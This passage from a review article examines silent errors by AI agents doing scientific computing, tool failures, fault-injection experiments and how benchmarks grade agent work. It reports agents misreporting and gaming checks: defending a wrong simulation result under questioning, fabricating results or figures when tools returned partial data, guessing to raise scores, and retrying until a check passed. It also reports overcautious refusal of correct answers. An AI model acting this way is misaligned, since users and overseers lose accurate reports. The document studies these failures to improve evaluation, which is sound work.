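where J_dep is the rate at which carbon arrives, J_etch the rate at which hydrogen removes it and Γ the number of sites on the surface. J_dep contains the factor (1 − θ), because carbon can settle only on bare copper. Claude's first version left this factor out. The copper filled up while the methane in the gas did not measurably decrease, and the agent explained this with the Damköhler number, which compares the speed of a reaction with the speed at which the gas flow supplies it.

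A later version included the factor but used an inverted formula for the gas density. The simulated graphene now covered 98.5% of the copper in half a second, which Chiang and He estimate is about 200 times too fast. The result still passed the usual numerical checks. The solver converged, coverage stayed between 0 and 1, and the methane balance was exact almost to rounding error. The researcher questioned the result three times, and each time the agent defended it with the Damköhler argument, either adding detail or presenting it differently.

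The argument was attractive because it is partly true. A low Damköhler number means that the gas supplies methane much faster than the surface uses it, so the concentration should hardly change. But it would also hardly change if the code had failed to connect the surface reaction to the gas, and a manual audit found this fault among several others. A low Damköhler number also doesn't explain why the copper would fill up in half a second. A rough hand calculation, dividing the number of surface sites by the deposition rate, gives a time on the order of 100 seconds.

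Confident misvalidation appeared in three of the four combinations of assistant and instructions. In one, GPT explained away a change in methane of about 10⁻¹⁵, a value the size of a rounding error, which suggests that the reaction consumed nothing. The study can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because one researcher worked through one problem once per combination and the GPT model changed partway. But it shows that an agent asked whether its own equations are complete may respond with a better defence of them.

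Chiang and He's two other examples concern checks that a wrong model can pass. Both assistants, when working without the literature, transported the methane with the term ∇·(**u**Y), where **u** is the gas velocity and Y the methane fraction. Written out, this is

∇·(**u**Y) = **u**·∇Y + Y ∇·**u**.

The last part vanishes in a liquid of constant density. In this reactor, the gas warms from 300 K to 1,273 K and expands about fourfold, so the term removes methane wherever the gas expands. This produced a depleted region near the copper, where a real reaction would also use up methane. The researcher could find the error by switching off the reaction, because the methane fraction should then be uniform. The correct term, ∇·(ρ**u**Y), includes the density ρ.

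In the other example, GPT set the gas speed at the inlet to 14.6 metres per second instead of 3.45. The check for that stage required the speed in the middle of the tube to be twice the inlet speed, which is true of smooth flow at any inlet speed. The error remained through thirteen more prompts.

An agent's checks can also repeat the mistake they are supposed to find. In *OSWorld-Science*, Claude Opus 5 had to read the structure of archangiumide, a large ring-shaped molecule, from a drawing. It worked out the positions of the atoms, converted the structure to another format and back, and recalculated the formula. The formula and the bonds were right, but the arrangement of some atoms in space was wrong. Every conversion preserved that error, and the run scored zero. A figure caption describes the agent's final check as revealing a mismatch, which doesn't quite agree with the rest of the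 paper's account. If the caption is right, the agent also ignored a correct warning. In another run, on a table of 17 variants of the HIV drug lenacapavir, the same model compared its work with the source's column headings and footnotes and got every row right. That run took 70 steps and the failed one took 68, so effort doesn't explain the difference.

### Why agents carry on

Zhang and colleagues speculate that the agents missed these signs because they lack unwritten practical knowledge, such as the normal size of a Wannier spread. They give much the same explanation for the errors that several models share. This explanation fits the spread better than the failure to converge, which the program reports explicitly. It also fits Claude's graphene model badly. That agent had repeatedly discussed self-limiting growth before it left out the factor that limits growth, so it had the knowledge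 but didn't apply it.

A direct test would give some agents a list of normal values and warning signs and withhold it from others, but none of these studies did that. Chiang and He came closest with the literature instructions, which cut the number of prompts at the final stage from 23 to 2 for GPT and from 11 to 4 for Claude. But the instructions prescribed equations and did not describe what a failed run looks like, and both assistants still defended their wrong results.

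*El Agente Quntur* (Pérez-Sánchez, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of 58 cooperating agents that runs the quantum chemistry program ORCA and consults manuals and papers as it works. On 17 exercises, each repeated five times, human experts gave Quntur an average of 90.5 points out of 100. Claude Code, using the same underlying model with web search and basic instructions for ORCA, got 61.7. Access to written knowledge at the right moment may be part of the reason. But Quntur also divides the work differently and passes failures up to a supervising agent, which can revise the plan, so the experiment doesn't isolate any single cause. The score covers planning and building the molecules as well as checking the results.

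Another explanation is that the agent can no longer see the warning when it needs it, because the log is long or the harness has dropped older output. *OSWorld-Science* partly tests this by varying how many recent screenshots Claude Opus 5 could see on 23 tasks with microscope images. The average score was 35.2% with one screenshot, 44.1% with five and 57.0% with ten, but it fell with fifteen. The agent also took fewer steps when it saw more screenshots, apparently because it could see its earlier actions and did not repeat them. However, each setting had only one run per task, and no difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The test also measured overall task success rather than responses to warnings, and it varied screenshots rather than text logs.

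The instructions may also encourage agents to submit an answer. In MDGYM, a missing answer scored the same as a wrong one, so guessing could raise the score but not lower it, unless the curators caught the guess. The prompt also asked for bare numbers and forbade explanation in the final response, so agents could not mention a failed check there. In CompMat-Bench's single tasks, the harness reminded the agent of the remaining time after every step and told it to submit before the deadline. Neither team varied these instructions, so their effect is unknown.

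Time pressure seems unlikely to be the main reason for the chromium nitride failures, at least for the faster models. Each workflow allowed five hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol's successful workflow runs took a median of 25 minutes, which would have left time to repeat a Wannier90 calculation. DeepSeek's took a median of 190 minutes, leaving less time. The graphene case had no such deadline, and a person was directly asking the agent whether the result was right.

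More thinking doesn't reliably help either. On the same 23 image tasks, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 44.1% at medium effort to 59.7% at maximum effort, but Claude Sonnet 5's barely improved. In the comparison with Quntur, Claude Code did no better at a higher effort setting.

The habit may extend well beyond simulation. In Corral, a 2026 study by Ríos-García and colleagues with more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific environments, agents ignored evidence in 68% of their traces and revised their beliefs in only 26%, according to Kumar and colleagues' summary. If agents neglect evidence this often across different fields, not knowing a fact about Wannier functions can be only part of the explanation. However, Kumar and colleagues don't separate program warnings from other kinds of evidence in their summary, and agents may well react more often to messages containing the word "error".

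## Tools that return wrong or partial data

Agents in chemistry and biology also request data from databases, such as a protein's structure or a molecule's energy, usually through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another). A correct request can still return a wrong value, an incomplete list, or a number without the unit or quality score needed to interpret it. These responses look normal, so the agent gets no warning.

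As with a bug in a simulation program, a final score can't distinguish a tool that returns wrong or partial data from an agent that misuses the tool. If an agent reports far too many proteins of some kind, it may have misnamed a search filter, or the database may have ignored a correct one. Better instructions would help only in the first case. If the benchmark's curators took their reference answer from the same faulty tool, the wrong number would be scored as correct.

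The fault can also lie in the server hosting the model, rather than in the agent or the database. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave the model gpt-oss-20b chemistry questions with tools that worked properly. It got 52% right when scored on final answers alone. But in many runs the server failed to parse the model's tool calls, and in the runs that the server handled properly, the model got 97% right.

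A faulty tool doesn't fully excuse the agent, which still decides how to word its answer. "The database returned 1,000 records" may be true when "there are 1,000 records" is false. What the agent could have known also matters. *SSCBench* (2026), a benchmark whose tests plant errors in tool responses, distinguishes runs in which a later response contradicted the planted error from runs in which none did. Both kinds of run can end with the same wrong answer, but the agent had a reason to doubt it only if a later response contradicted the error.

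### The ToolUniverse audit

ToolUniverse is a large collection of wrappers, small programs that pass requests and results between an agent and a scientific tool or database. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, used it to find out where information gets lost. They count a silent failure when a call appears to succeed but returns information that is incomplete, altered, ambiguous or otherwise insufficient for the task, and nothing adequately tells the agent or user about the limitation. This definition is broader than the one used so far because it doesn't require the final answer to be wrong.

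An audit of 63 databases and tools used a language model to read each one's manuals, release notes and bug reports and propose possible failures. An agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a small model, then answered questions designed to provoke those failures, and another agent judged the results. For 15 of these databases and tools, two team members repeated the tests by hand and confirmed 91 failures in 198 test cases. They traced 52 to the API and 25 to the wrapper, and couldn't determine the source of three.

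The team sorted the failures by seven places where they can start.

| Where the failure starts | Example |
|---|---|
| The database or tool itself | ChIP-Atlas files a chemically modified form of the protein SMAD3 under plain SMAD3 |
| A feature missing from the API | KEGG's website can reconstruct biological pathways, but its API can't |
| Part of a feature missing from the API | Expression Atlas returns gene activity without the unit |
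| A feature missing from the wrapper | No wrapper returns AMPSphere's overall totals, which its API provides |
| Part of a feature missing from the wrapper | The wrapper for BV-BRC, a database of microbes, drops the quality scores of genomes |
| The agent can't use the output | None confirmed |
| The agent misreads the output | The agent took a ChIP-Atlas peak score of 500 for a count |

The peak score is −10 log₁₀ q, where q is the expected share of false discoveries among peaks at least this strong. A score of 500 means q = 10⁻⁵⁰. The tool's documentation gives the formula, so this mistake was the agent's.

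### A list that stops at 1,000

The Electron Microscopy Data Bank (EMDB) has more than 61,000 entries, most of them three-dimensional maps of molecules. A search through ToolUniverse returns at most 1,000. Suppose a user asks what share of ribosome maps are sharper than 3 ångströms, and 4,000 entries match the search for ribosomes. The agent gets the first 1,000 with a success status and correctly calculates the share for those, not for all 4,000.

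If the list runs from oldest to newest, it contains the blurrier maps of earlier years. If 10% of the first 1,000 maps are sharp enough and 50% of the other 3,000 are, the true share is (100 + 1,500) / 4,000, or 40%, but the agent reports 10%. Singh and colleagues call it "silent amplification" when the agent turns a limit on one response into a claim about the whole database.

The agent had reason to suspect a cap, since a search rarely matches exactly 1,000 entries by chance. It could have requested the next page or, if the tool didn't allow that, searched year by year and combined the lists. Otherwise, it could have reported that the figure covers only the first 1,000 entries. The cap wouldn't affect a search for a rare molecule with 300 matches.

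The auditors describe this failure as an API cap in one passage but classify it under the wrapper in another, so the split of 52 to 25 is approximate.

The count of 91 out of 198 is not a failure rate for scientific tools, because the test cases came from a search for likely trouble, as Singh and colleagues stress. They say in one account that they chose the 15 tools at random, and in another that they picked tools with documented candidate failures, which would push the count up further. Some of the 91 are missing features, and an agent doesn't mislead anyone by reporting that it can't reconstruct a pathway. At least one was ordinary misuse, in which the agent searched a register of clinical trials for a longer phrase than the register recognises and found nothing.

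Using a small model probably inflates only part of the count. A stronger model might have looked up the formula for the peak score. No model can read a quality score that the wrapper has dropped, but a stronger one might notice that the score is missing and query the database directly.

### Filters that the server ignores

In other cases the request contains a small mistake and the server doesn't report it. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested 15 public research APIs using searches with plausible but wrong filter names. Ten of the APIs ignored at least one wrong name and returned the unfiltered count with a success status. ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, returned 2,921,148 instead of 4,225, and the protein database UniProt returned 55,460 instead of 666. Six of the 14 APIs they could test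 for it also shortened an overlong page of results without returning an error.

In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for what predicts silent failures in commercial services. An API usually comes with a schema, a machine-readable description of the settings it accepts. When the schema restricted a setting, for example by listing the legal values, all 111 faulty requests got an error. When only the documentation stated the restriction, 44 of 61 failed silently.

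The team then gave ordinary search tasks to 12 models. For one setting, the documentation showed only one example out of at least 18 accepted terms, and all 88 attempts to use the setting returned no results. In 41% of the 94 full runs that ended on an empty result, the agents told the user that nothing existed, and in 12% they invented a figure. They tried another term in 11 runs, and none of those attempts worked. When the team added the accepted terms to the schema, none of 89 attempts failed.

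Li and colleagues disclose that they are affiliated with Monid, the company that connected them to these services. Monid's checker produced 110 of the 111 error messages, so that result mainly shows that a checker can enforce a rule it has been given. The finding about the models doesn't depend on the checker, because listing the terms also changed what the models wrote.

### Breaking a tool on purpose

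Audits find faults in real tools, but they don't control what the agent sees. In fault-injection experiments, researchers corrupt a tool's response themselves, so they know exactly what is wrong with it. The studies here build on *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), which gave five language models 300 arithmetic problems and the output of a broken calculator. The calculator changed a digit, shifted the number's magnitude or flipped its sign.

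Models given wrong results by a calculator often copied them and made up justifications. Their accuracy was up to 47% lower than with no calculator. A one-line disclaimer that the tool could be wrong helped the weaker models most. With step-by-step reasoning, it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81%, but GPT-4's only from 86% to 89%. However, when the models had to accept or reject 300 correct and 300 incorrect outputs, warnings made the smaller ones reject many correct outputs too.

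Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gave six models multi-step tasks, such as booking travel, planted one fault per run, and scored whether the agent noticed separately from whether it recovered. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs when the tool returned an error message, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the call had succeeded, so the 58.8% probably includes some false alarms.

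A run counted as recovered if it left the simulated environment in the same final state as a fault-free run of the same model. Runs with a wrong value recovered 60.4% of the time, about as often as two fault-free runs matched each other (63.3%). However, a wrong value that the agent only reads changes what the agent tells the user but not the environment, so a benchmark that scores the final state would not detect the error.

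Kraishan also told two of the models to check after every call whether the result was what they expected, but their detection rate for wrong values barely changed, from 60.6% to 59.6%. Sun and colleagues' disclaimer may have worked better because their models had only one output to judge, or because it stated outright that the tool could be wrong. Neither study separates these two explanations.

Arithmetic errors are easier for a model to catch because it can redo the sum. In Adeniji and colleagues' chemistry task, agents had to look up molecular energies, and some look-ups returned the value for a different molecule or temperature, or one that was off by 0.5% to 3%. The agents used the wrong value in 681 of the 702 cases the team could classify. When the first look-up was faulty, the models answered only 2% to 4% of questions correctly, compared with 75% to 86% when it was correct. Three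 of the models had rerun 41% to 70% of faulty calculations in an arithmetic task, but no model reran any in the chemistry task, which used the same calculator.

An agent that accepts an energy that is 1% off is hard to blame, because nothing in the response reveals the error. In this experiment, each call had only a 15% chance of a fault, so a second look-up would usually have exposed the error. Repeating the look-up would not expose a wrong entry in a database, because the database would return the same value every time.

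Partial data seems to lead agents to fabricate results more often than an outright refusal does. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford planted realistic faults such as locked databases, missing permissions and truncated results. In between 6% and 26% of the faulty runs, the agent confidently reported a result it had never obtained. The rate rose to as much as 38% when the tool returned part of the data, whereas agents mostly reported the failure when access was simply denied.

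### Warnings, permission to abstain and withheld values

Dip and colleagues tested whether agents would admit a failure if the prompt allowed it, which MDGYM's curators did not test. Agents had to use a catalogue of 400 made-up samples to count those that met two or three conditions. The catalogue returned only the count, and it gave the same wrong count every time.

To detect a fault, the harness sent extra queries and checked whether the counts added up:

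N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A).

Suppose the catalogue has 120 tumour samples, of which 90 passed quality control. A working API returns 90 for samples that passed and 30 for samples that didn't, for a total of 120. An API that ignores the quality filter returns 120 both times, for a total of 240. The harness can therefore detect that the count is unreliable without having the correct one.

The team compared several ways of acting on this check, using seven open models.

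| What the harness did | Wrong answers, faulty catalogue | Correct answers, working catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Warned the agent | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Warned the agent and allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| Withheld the count | 1.7% | 84.9% |

The warning alone changed little, although the agents registered it. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. Some of those answers would not be silent errors, since the user could see that the number was suspect, but the team still counted them as wrong.

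Allowing models to abstain reduced wrong answers more than any other change to the instructions, but between 0% and 59% of answers were still wrong, depending on the model. The permission also had to be paired with evidence from a check, since a prompt that allowed abstention without one left 73.3% of answers wrong.

In the last row, the harness removed the count from the response and accepted only a count that had passed the check. If the agent kept submitting another number, the harness rejected it twice and then answered that the count could not be determined. When the harness instead left the failed count visible, some agents kept trying other queries until one passed, and up to 24.8% of a model's answers were wrong.

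Newer models had the same weakness. Without a check, GPT-5.6 Sol reported a wrong count in 89.4% of faulty runs, more than the open models' average. A warning with permission to abstain cut Sol's rate to 2.3%, but GPT-5.6 Terra still reported a wrong count in 35.9% of faulty runs and Luna in 45.1%. Withholding the count brought all three to 1.4% or less. The team can't release the logs of these three models, so outsiders can't recheck the figures.

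### What abstaining costs

An agent that abstains also gives up answers it would have got right. With the faulty catalogue, unguarded agents still gave the correct count in 16.4% of runs. Permission to abstain after a warning reduced this to 5.0%, and withholding the count reduced it to 2.4%.

How much this matters depends on how often tools fail. If a quarter of the calls are faulty, Dip and colleagues' figures imply that 100 tasks without a check yield about 68 right answers and 22 wrong ones. Withholding the count yields about 64 right answers and 2 wrong ones, and the agent leaves the rest unresolved. This avoids roughly five wrong answers for each right one lost, which is a good trade for almost any user.

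Withholding results loses more right answers for each wrong one avoided when the check wasn't designed for the fault. On six new kinds of fault, withholding cut wrong answers from 61.1% to 24.5% and right ones from 38.9% to 19.0%, avoiding fewer than two wrong answers for each right one lost. The check missed some of these faults because they kept the sums consistent. In other cases it withheld a count that happened to be right. A user who wants a rough figure might prefer to see the number with a note.

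A cautious agent can also refuse when nothing is wrong. When the team told the three GPT-5.6 models to run the consistency check themselves, wrong answers with the faulty catalogue fell to 4.5%, but correct answers with the working one fell from 92.1% to 20.4%. Sun and colleagues' smaller models had similarly rejected correct sums. When the harness ran the check and withheld only the counts that failed it, the GPT-5.6 models got 98.1% right with the working catalogue.

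The harness can instead try to repair the answer by recounting another way. This recovered many correct counts for the faults it was built for, but on the new kinds of fault it labelled 49 wrong repairs as verified, which is worse for the user than an unlabelled number.

Abstaining has less of a downside when the agent can still find the answer. Dip and colleagues tested agents on nine real databases, with one filter name changed in the documentation. Unguarded agents were right 3.5% of the time. When the harness rejected any filter name missing from the API's published list, accuracy rose to 70.8%, because the agents could look for the proper name and try again. The rejection exposed an otherwise silent error, and agents handle visible errors much better.

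Neither remedy would help much with a wrong energy value in a chemistry database, because the filter name is correct and a single value has no sum to check. The team found that all 43 operations that search or list records allow an exact check, but only five of the 16 that fetch one record by its identifier do. For the other 11, the agent would have to compare the value with a second source or recalculate it.

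## Grading the answer, the settings and the steps

A harness that withholds a suspect count must act while the agent is still working, without the right answer to compare against. A benchmark's grader has the finished run and usually a reference answer. It can compare the final number with the reference, check the effective settings in the input files (the values the program actually uses, whether or not the agent wrote them), or check the steps in the trajectory. A grader that checks only one of these will sometimes pass wrong work (a false acceptance) or fail correct work (a false rejection).

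The table applies the three approaches to errors from earlier sections, assuming that the checker knows the correct settings and steps.

| Error | Final number, within 5% | Settings | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| com option applied to seven lithium ions | Found | Found | Found |
| com option applied to fifty lithium ions | Missed | Found | Found |
| Two wrong settings whose effects cancel | Missed | Found | Found |
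| Slope divided by four instead of six | Found | Missed | Found |
| Wrong snapshot after misreading a log | Missed if the density is close | Missed | Found |
| Poor fit that the agent didn't mention | Missed if the value is close | Missed | Found |
| Van der Waals correction never set | Found if the effect is large | Found | Easily missed, since no step mentions it |

### The final number

If the reference answer is r and the tolerance is t, the grader accepts any value x for which |x − r| ≤ t·r, whatever caused the error. The com option's error shrinks as the number of ions grows, so it falls within a 5% tolerance in any box with 20 or more ions. It falls within a 10% tolerance, the default for computed results in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, in any box with ten or more.

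A narrower tolerance would catch more of these errors, but it would also fail more correct simulations, because their results vary. If correct runs scatter around the reference with a standard deviation of 5%, a 5% tolerance fails about a third of them, and passing 95% requires a tolerance of about 10%. Diffusion coefficients calculated from only a few ions can easily scatter this much.

Even a narrow tolerance can miss errors that cancel. With seven ions, the com option multiplies the result by 6/7, or 0.857. Diffusion speeds up with temperature roughly as exp(−E/k_BT), where E is the energy barrier an ion has to cross. If E is 0.2 eV, setting the thermostat to 304 K instead of 298 K multiplies the result by 1.166. Together, the two errors multiply the result by 0.9995, so the run passes. A second task with fourteen ions in a bigger box would expose both mistakes, because the com factor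 would be 13/14 and the product 1.08.

A grader that checks the final number can catch mistakes that nobody foresaw. An agent that divides by four instead of six gets an answer 50% too high, and the grader fails it without a rule about the number of spatial dimensions.

An answer with many values gives errors less room to cancel. Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026), in *BixBench3*, gave agents the raw data and methods of 20 published biology studies and asked them to recreate 138 of the studies' result files, such as tables of gene counts. The grader compares the rows, columns and values of each file with the published version. For numerical values it uses Lin's concordance coefficient,

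ρ_c = 2s_xy / (s_x² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)²),

where s_x² and s_y² are the variances of the two sets of values, s_xy is their covariance, and x̄ and ȳ are their means. If an agent reports every value twice too large, an ordinary correlation is still a perfect 1, but ρ_c is at most 0.8. However, the grader takes logarithms of some data first, which turns a factor of two into a constant shift. If the base-2 logarithms of the values have a standard deviation of 3, ρ_c is then 0.95, and the wrong scale hardly shows.

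The grader multiplies a file's scores for rows, columns and values, and passes the file if the product is at least 0.80. A file that scores 0.93, 0.93 and 0.92 gets 0.796 and fails. To set the threshold, biologists rated 25 files from one model, GLM 5.2, for how well they preserved the meaning of the originals. The files they considered at least mostly accurate averaged 0.80. Because 0.80 is an average, some files that the experts accepted would fail, unless those files all scored about the same.

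The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced 48% of the files on average. Claude Opus 5 came seventh with 41%, largely because it broke the format rules in three tasks. In one, it changed the required column names, and the grader treated those columns as missing. Without those three tasks, it would have been second, almost level with GPT-5.6 Sol. A user could rename the columns, so these failures are weak evidence that the analysis was wrong.

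### The effective settings

The 94 tasks in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark contain 1,191 checks, some on input files and some on computed results. The team sorted all but 14 of the checks into four main kinds, and those 14 concern things like ordering and syntax.

| Kind of check | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 696 | The plane-wave cutoff must be at least a set minimum |
| Subset | 184 | Spin polarisation must be on if the material is magnetic |
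| Physical equivalence | 192 | A crystal shifted as a whole counts as the same crystal |
| Exact match | 105 | A whole number or a sign must equal the reference |

A range check suits the cutoff because the energy converges as the cutoff rises, so any value above the minimum is acceptable. Range checks also cover computed results. In the chromium nitride study, the agent must report a difference between two magnetic wave energies that is within 10% of 6.1272 meV.

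Subset checks cover only the settings that matter for the original paper's claim. For example, spin polarisation lets electrons of opposite spin have different densities. Without it, a calculation on a magnet can converge smoothly to a state with no magnetism. The setting makes no difference for a non-magnetic material, so the grader ignores it.

Checking physical equivalence takes more work, because shifting a crystal changes every coordinate in its file but not the structure itself. The team wrote a program that tests whether a shift turns the submitted structure into the reference. Only 9% of the checks require an exact match.

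Checking settings can catch an error before anyone runs the simulation, however small the error's effect. It catches the missing van der Waals correction immediately, and would catch both of the cancelling mistakes in the lithium example if the grader had rules for the com option and the temperature. But it only finds errors in settings that somebody thought to check, and it misses any made after the input file is written, such as a misread log or a wrong conversion.

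Long lists of checks also make false rejections more likely, because a task passes only if every check passes. The median task has 12 checks and the longest has 55. If each check had an independent 1% chance of rejecting a correct answer, correct work would fail the median task 11% of the time and the longest 42% of the time. EpiBench carries the same risk because it requires every field to be right. Zhang and colleagues had a materials researcher review each task, partly to see whether an essentially correct answer could fail.

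In some scripts the effective setting isn't obvious from the text. LAMMPS has a *jump* command that lets a script skip or repeat lines, so a setting may appear in the file but never take effect. Park and colleagues found this command in nine of their 350 copper deposition scripts. Their list of pass-or-fail questions didn't cover it, so they graded those nine by hand.

### Grading each stage with precomputed output

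To study the steps, Park and colleagues split the lithium calculation into five stages and put a gate after each one. An agent that passes a gate starts the next stage with output the team computed in advance, while one that fails stops there. They call this gated evaluation.

| Stage | What the gate checks |
|---|---|
| Build the box of molecules | Composition, periodic boundaries, size of the box, largest force on an atom, distance between lithium ions |
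| First constant-pressure run, with heavy hydrogen | Script, against a list of questions |
| Second constant-pressure run, with normal hydrogen | Script, against a list of questions |
| Constant-volume run | Script, and the volume of the starting snapshot to within 0.001% |
| Diffusion coefficient | Reported value to within 0.001 × 10⁻⁶ cm²/s |

The volume check shows which snapshot the agent used, because the box size changes slightly throughout the constant-pressure run. An agent that picked the wrong snapshot will almost always have the wrong volume, even if its final answer is close.

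The last gate is also much stricter than an ordinary tolerance. For a coefficient of 2 × 10⁻⁶, it allows an error of 0.05%, a hundredth of the 5% that Kumar and colleagues allow. This is possible because every agent analyses the same saved simulation, so correct answers no longer vary, and because the method is prescribed. An agent that fitted the line from 10% to 90% of the time range would probably fail, although its method may be sound. The gates therefore test whether the agent followed the written procedure, a narrower question than whether it can measure diffusion.

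With low reasoning effort, the basic system passed all five gates in 29.7% of 300 runs. The success rate rose to 74.7% after the team added three components, one at a time. With medium effort, the full system passed 90.0% of 100 runs, all on one of the three solvents.

The first component was a rule that the agent running the simulation must pass on its results in a shared format, with a description of what they mean. In the basic system, the analysis agent read LAMMPS's log directly and sometimes guessed its layout wrongly. With the rule, the pass rate among runs that reached the fourth stage rose by 29.9 percentage points, and errors in handing over data disappeared.

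The second component, the pair of reviewing models described earlier, raised the pass rate at the last stage by 14.8 points. Most of this gain came from a drop in errors that a user would have had trouble noticing. Among runs that reached that stage, the share that failed with a value within a factor of two of the reference fell from 17.8% to 7.5%.

The third component gave the system records of earlier successful runs on another solvent, which added 6.4 points spread over all the stages.

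Pass rates multiply across stages. An agent that passes each of five stages 94% of the time completes all five in 73% of runs, close to the 74.7% that Park and colleagues measured. At 98% per stage, it completes all five in 90% of runs. A score for the whole task is therefore a poor guide to how the agent would do on a longer one, while pass rates for each stage at least allow an estimate.

The gates can be too strict because they identify the stages by counting the jobs an agent submits, and a fourth submission counts as a failure at the last stage. An agent that noticed its own mistake and sensibly reran a simulation would fail.

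*OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) also grades each step, but it lets mistakes carry over. Its 97 biology tasks consist of 662 smaller requests, which the agent receives one after another in a single session. A program compares each answer with a key and recognises synonyms, such as PD-L1 and B7-H1 for the gene CD274. Every system tested scored lower on requests that depended on its earlier answers. Some of those failures may come from earlier mistakes, because the agent continues from its own files rather than correct ones. This method is closer to what happens to a user than Park and colleagues' method, but it separates the stages less cleanly.

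In Shaked and Nagisetty's gated mode, an answer that scores below 0.7 goes back to the agent, which may try up to three times. Average scores rose by 0.09 to 0.13, but they warn that some of the gain may come from guessing. On multiple-choice questions, agents tended to work through the options until one passed. A user who doesn't know the answer can't give this feedback, so scores with retries overstate how well an agent would do for that user.

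### Thirty full runs

In a gated evaluation, the agent never sees a simulation that went badly. To find out what happens when it can, Park and colleagues ran their system 30 times with real simulations, at medium effort and with the first two components. Twenty-two runs had no errors, four had benign errors and four had silent errors.

In four of the eight runs with errors, the agent made mistakes that the gates check for. In the other four, described earlier, it reported a value from a poor fit, once without telling the user. The gated evaluation could not have found that silent error, but the other three silent errors were of kinds that the gates detect.

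The team then repeated the 30 runs with a single GPT-5 agent, which had all the tools, instructions and written knowledge of the larger system in one context. Seventeen runs passed, twelve had silent errors and one had a loud error. If the two systems had the same true rate of silent errors, a gap this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time. Park and colleagues caution that they didn't try to build the best possible single agent, so the result doesn't show that several agents are generally more reliable than one.

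The comparison also found mistakes that grading only the final number would miss. In four runs, the single agent skipped the step that makes hydrogen heavier. This doubled the computing time of that stage, but a mistake of this kind does not make the answer wrong. The single agent used only 55% as many GPT-5 output tokens, but its errors were harder to classify because the experts had to read one long transcript instead of separate records for each subtask.

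### Models that classify failures

Reading every step by hand is slow, so several teams use a model as a process judge, which grades the steps as well as the answer. Koch and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a shortened trajectory of each run, the agent's description of its methods, the task, previews of the files and a summary of the grades. The judge could assign up to ten labels. Five concern the analysis: the agent misread the inputs, replaced the prescribed method, used the right method with wrong parameters, left out data, or wrote invented or placeholder values. The others cover failed installations, wrong output formats, stopping early, wasting time and repeating the same failed command.

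Across the 13 models, those with more labels had lower scores (correlation −0.92). This correlation is weaker support for the labels than it seems, because the judge had seen the grades and could have looked harder for faults in failed runs. The biologists' ratings of 25 files tested the file scores, not the labels.

The label for wrong parameters was less common among the lowest-scoring runs than among runs overall. Koch and colleagues think this is probably because an agent has to get far enough to use a method before it can misuse it. The label most relevant to silent errors is therefore more common in runs that otherwise look competent. A count of all failures would consist mostly of agents that gave up or got stuck, which any user would notice.

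None of the ten labels records whether the agent told the user about the problem. Such a label was possible, because each agent had to write a methods file disclosing any substitutions, skipped steps and failed commands. A judge could compare that file with the trajectory and mark any that the agent left out.

Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) come closer to this in *K-Bench*. They took 178 requests that scientists had sent to their company's online agent, ran each with nine models, and had three model judges read the transcripts and open the files. The most common failure label was overclaiming, which appeared in 31.4% of the assessments. In 47.9% of the runs, the agent left no file.

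Shaked and Nagisetty used Claude Opus 5 to label failures in a sample of 150 requests. They added three labels to Koch and colleagues' ten, for answers that include too much, include too little, or select by the wrong criterion. Selecting too many or too few results was the most common failure for every system, making up 25% to 71% of all labels.

They also tested how consistent the judge was, by running it more than once on the same failures. Its labels agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck,

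κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.76 means 88%. But a judge can make the same mistake every time, and Shaked and Nagisetty acknowledge that they didn't compare its labels with those of people.

A fixed list of labels also hides failures that nobody anticipated, so the team had the judge describe each failure in its own words, and a program grouped similar descriptions. The 12 resulting groups included testing only a list of genes that the agent had written itself and writing the whole answer from memory. The groups covered 42% of the failures, and most of the rest were too unusual to form a group. For Grok 4.3, answers from memory made up half of the grouped failures, compared with at most 7% for any other system.

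This analysis covered only answers that scored below 0.7, so it would miss a wrong method that produced an acceptable answer. *BiomniBench*, which Qu and colleagues published in May 2026, also evaluates the process. Shaked and Nagisetty list its data-analysis tasks among those that end after one request, so the tasks can't show how an early mistake affects a later request.

Whether people or models should grade depends on the question. Models do well on yes-or-no questions about a script, such as whether the time step is 1 femtosecond. Park and colleagues' automatic check agreed with human graders on all 84 scripts they compared in the gated evaluation, which suggests an error rate of at most about 4%. Models are less dependable on broader questions, such as whether a scientist would accept the work. Brueckner and colleagues' three judges, who didn't know which model had produced which run,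 ranked the models in a similar order but disagreed about how good they were. Depending on the judge, zero, one or two of the nine models reached the score for acceptable work, and there were no human ratings to show which judge was right. It is sensible to have models check every run against specific questions, and have experts read a random sample that includes runs the models passed.

### How many runs are enough

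Silent errors that occur only sometimes are easy to miss in a small test. Park and colleagues' system made them in 4 of 30 runs. If that is its true rate, the chance that five runs show none is

(26/30)⁵ ≈ 0.49.

About half of all five-run tests would therefore show no silent errors. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a tester needs 21 runs. The true rate is uncertain, since 4 out of 30 is compatible with anything from about 5% to 30%. At 5%, the tester would need 59 runs. A system with no silent errors in five runs could still have a true rate as high as 45%.

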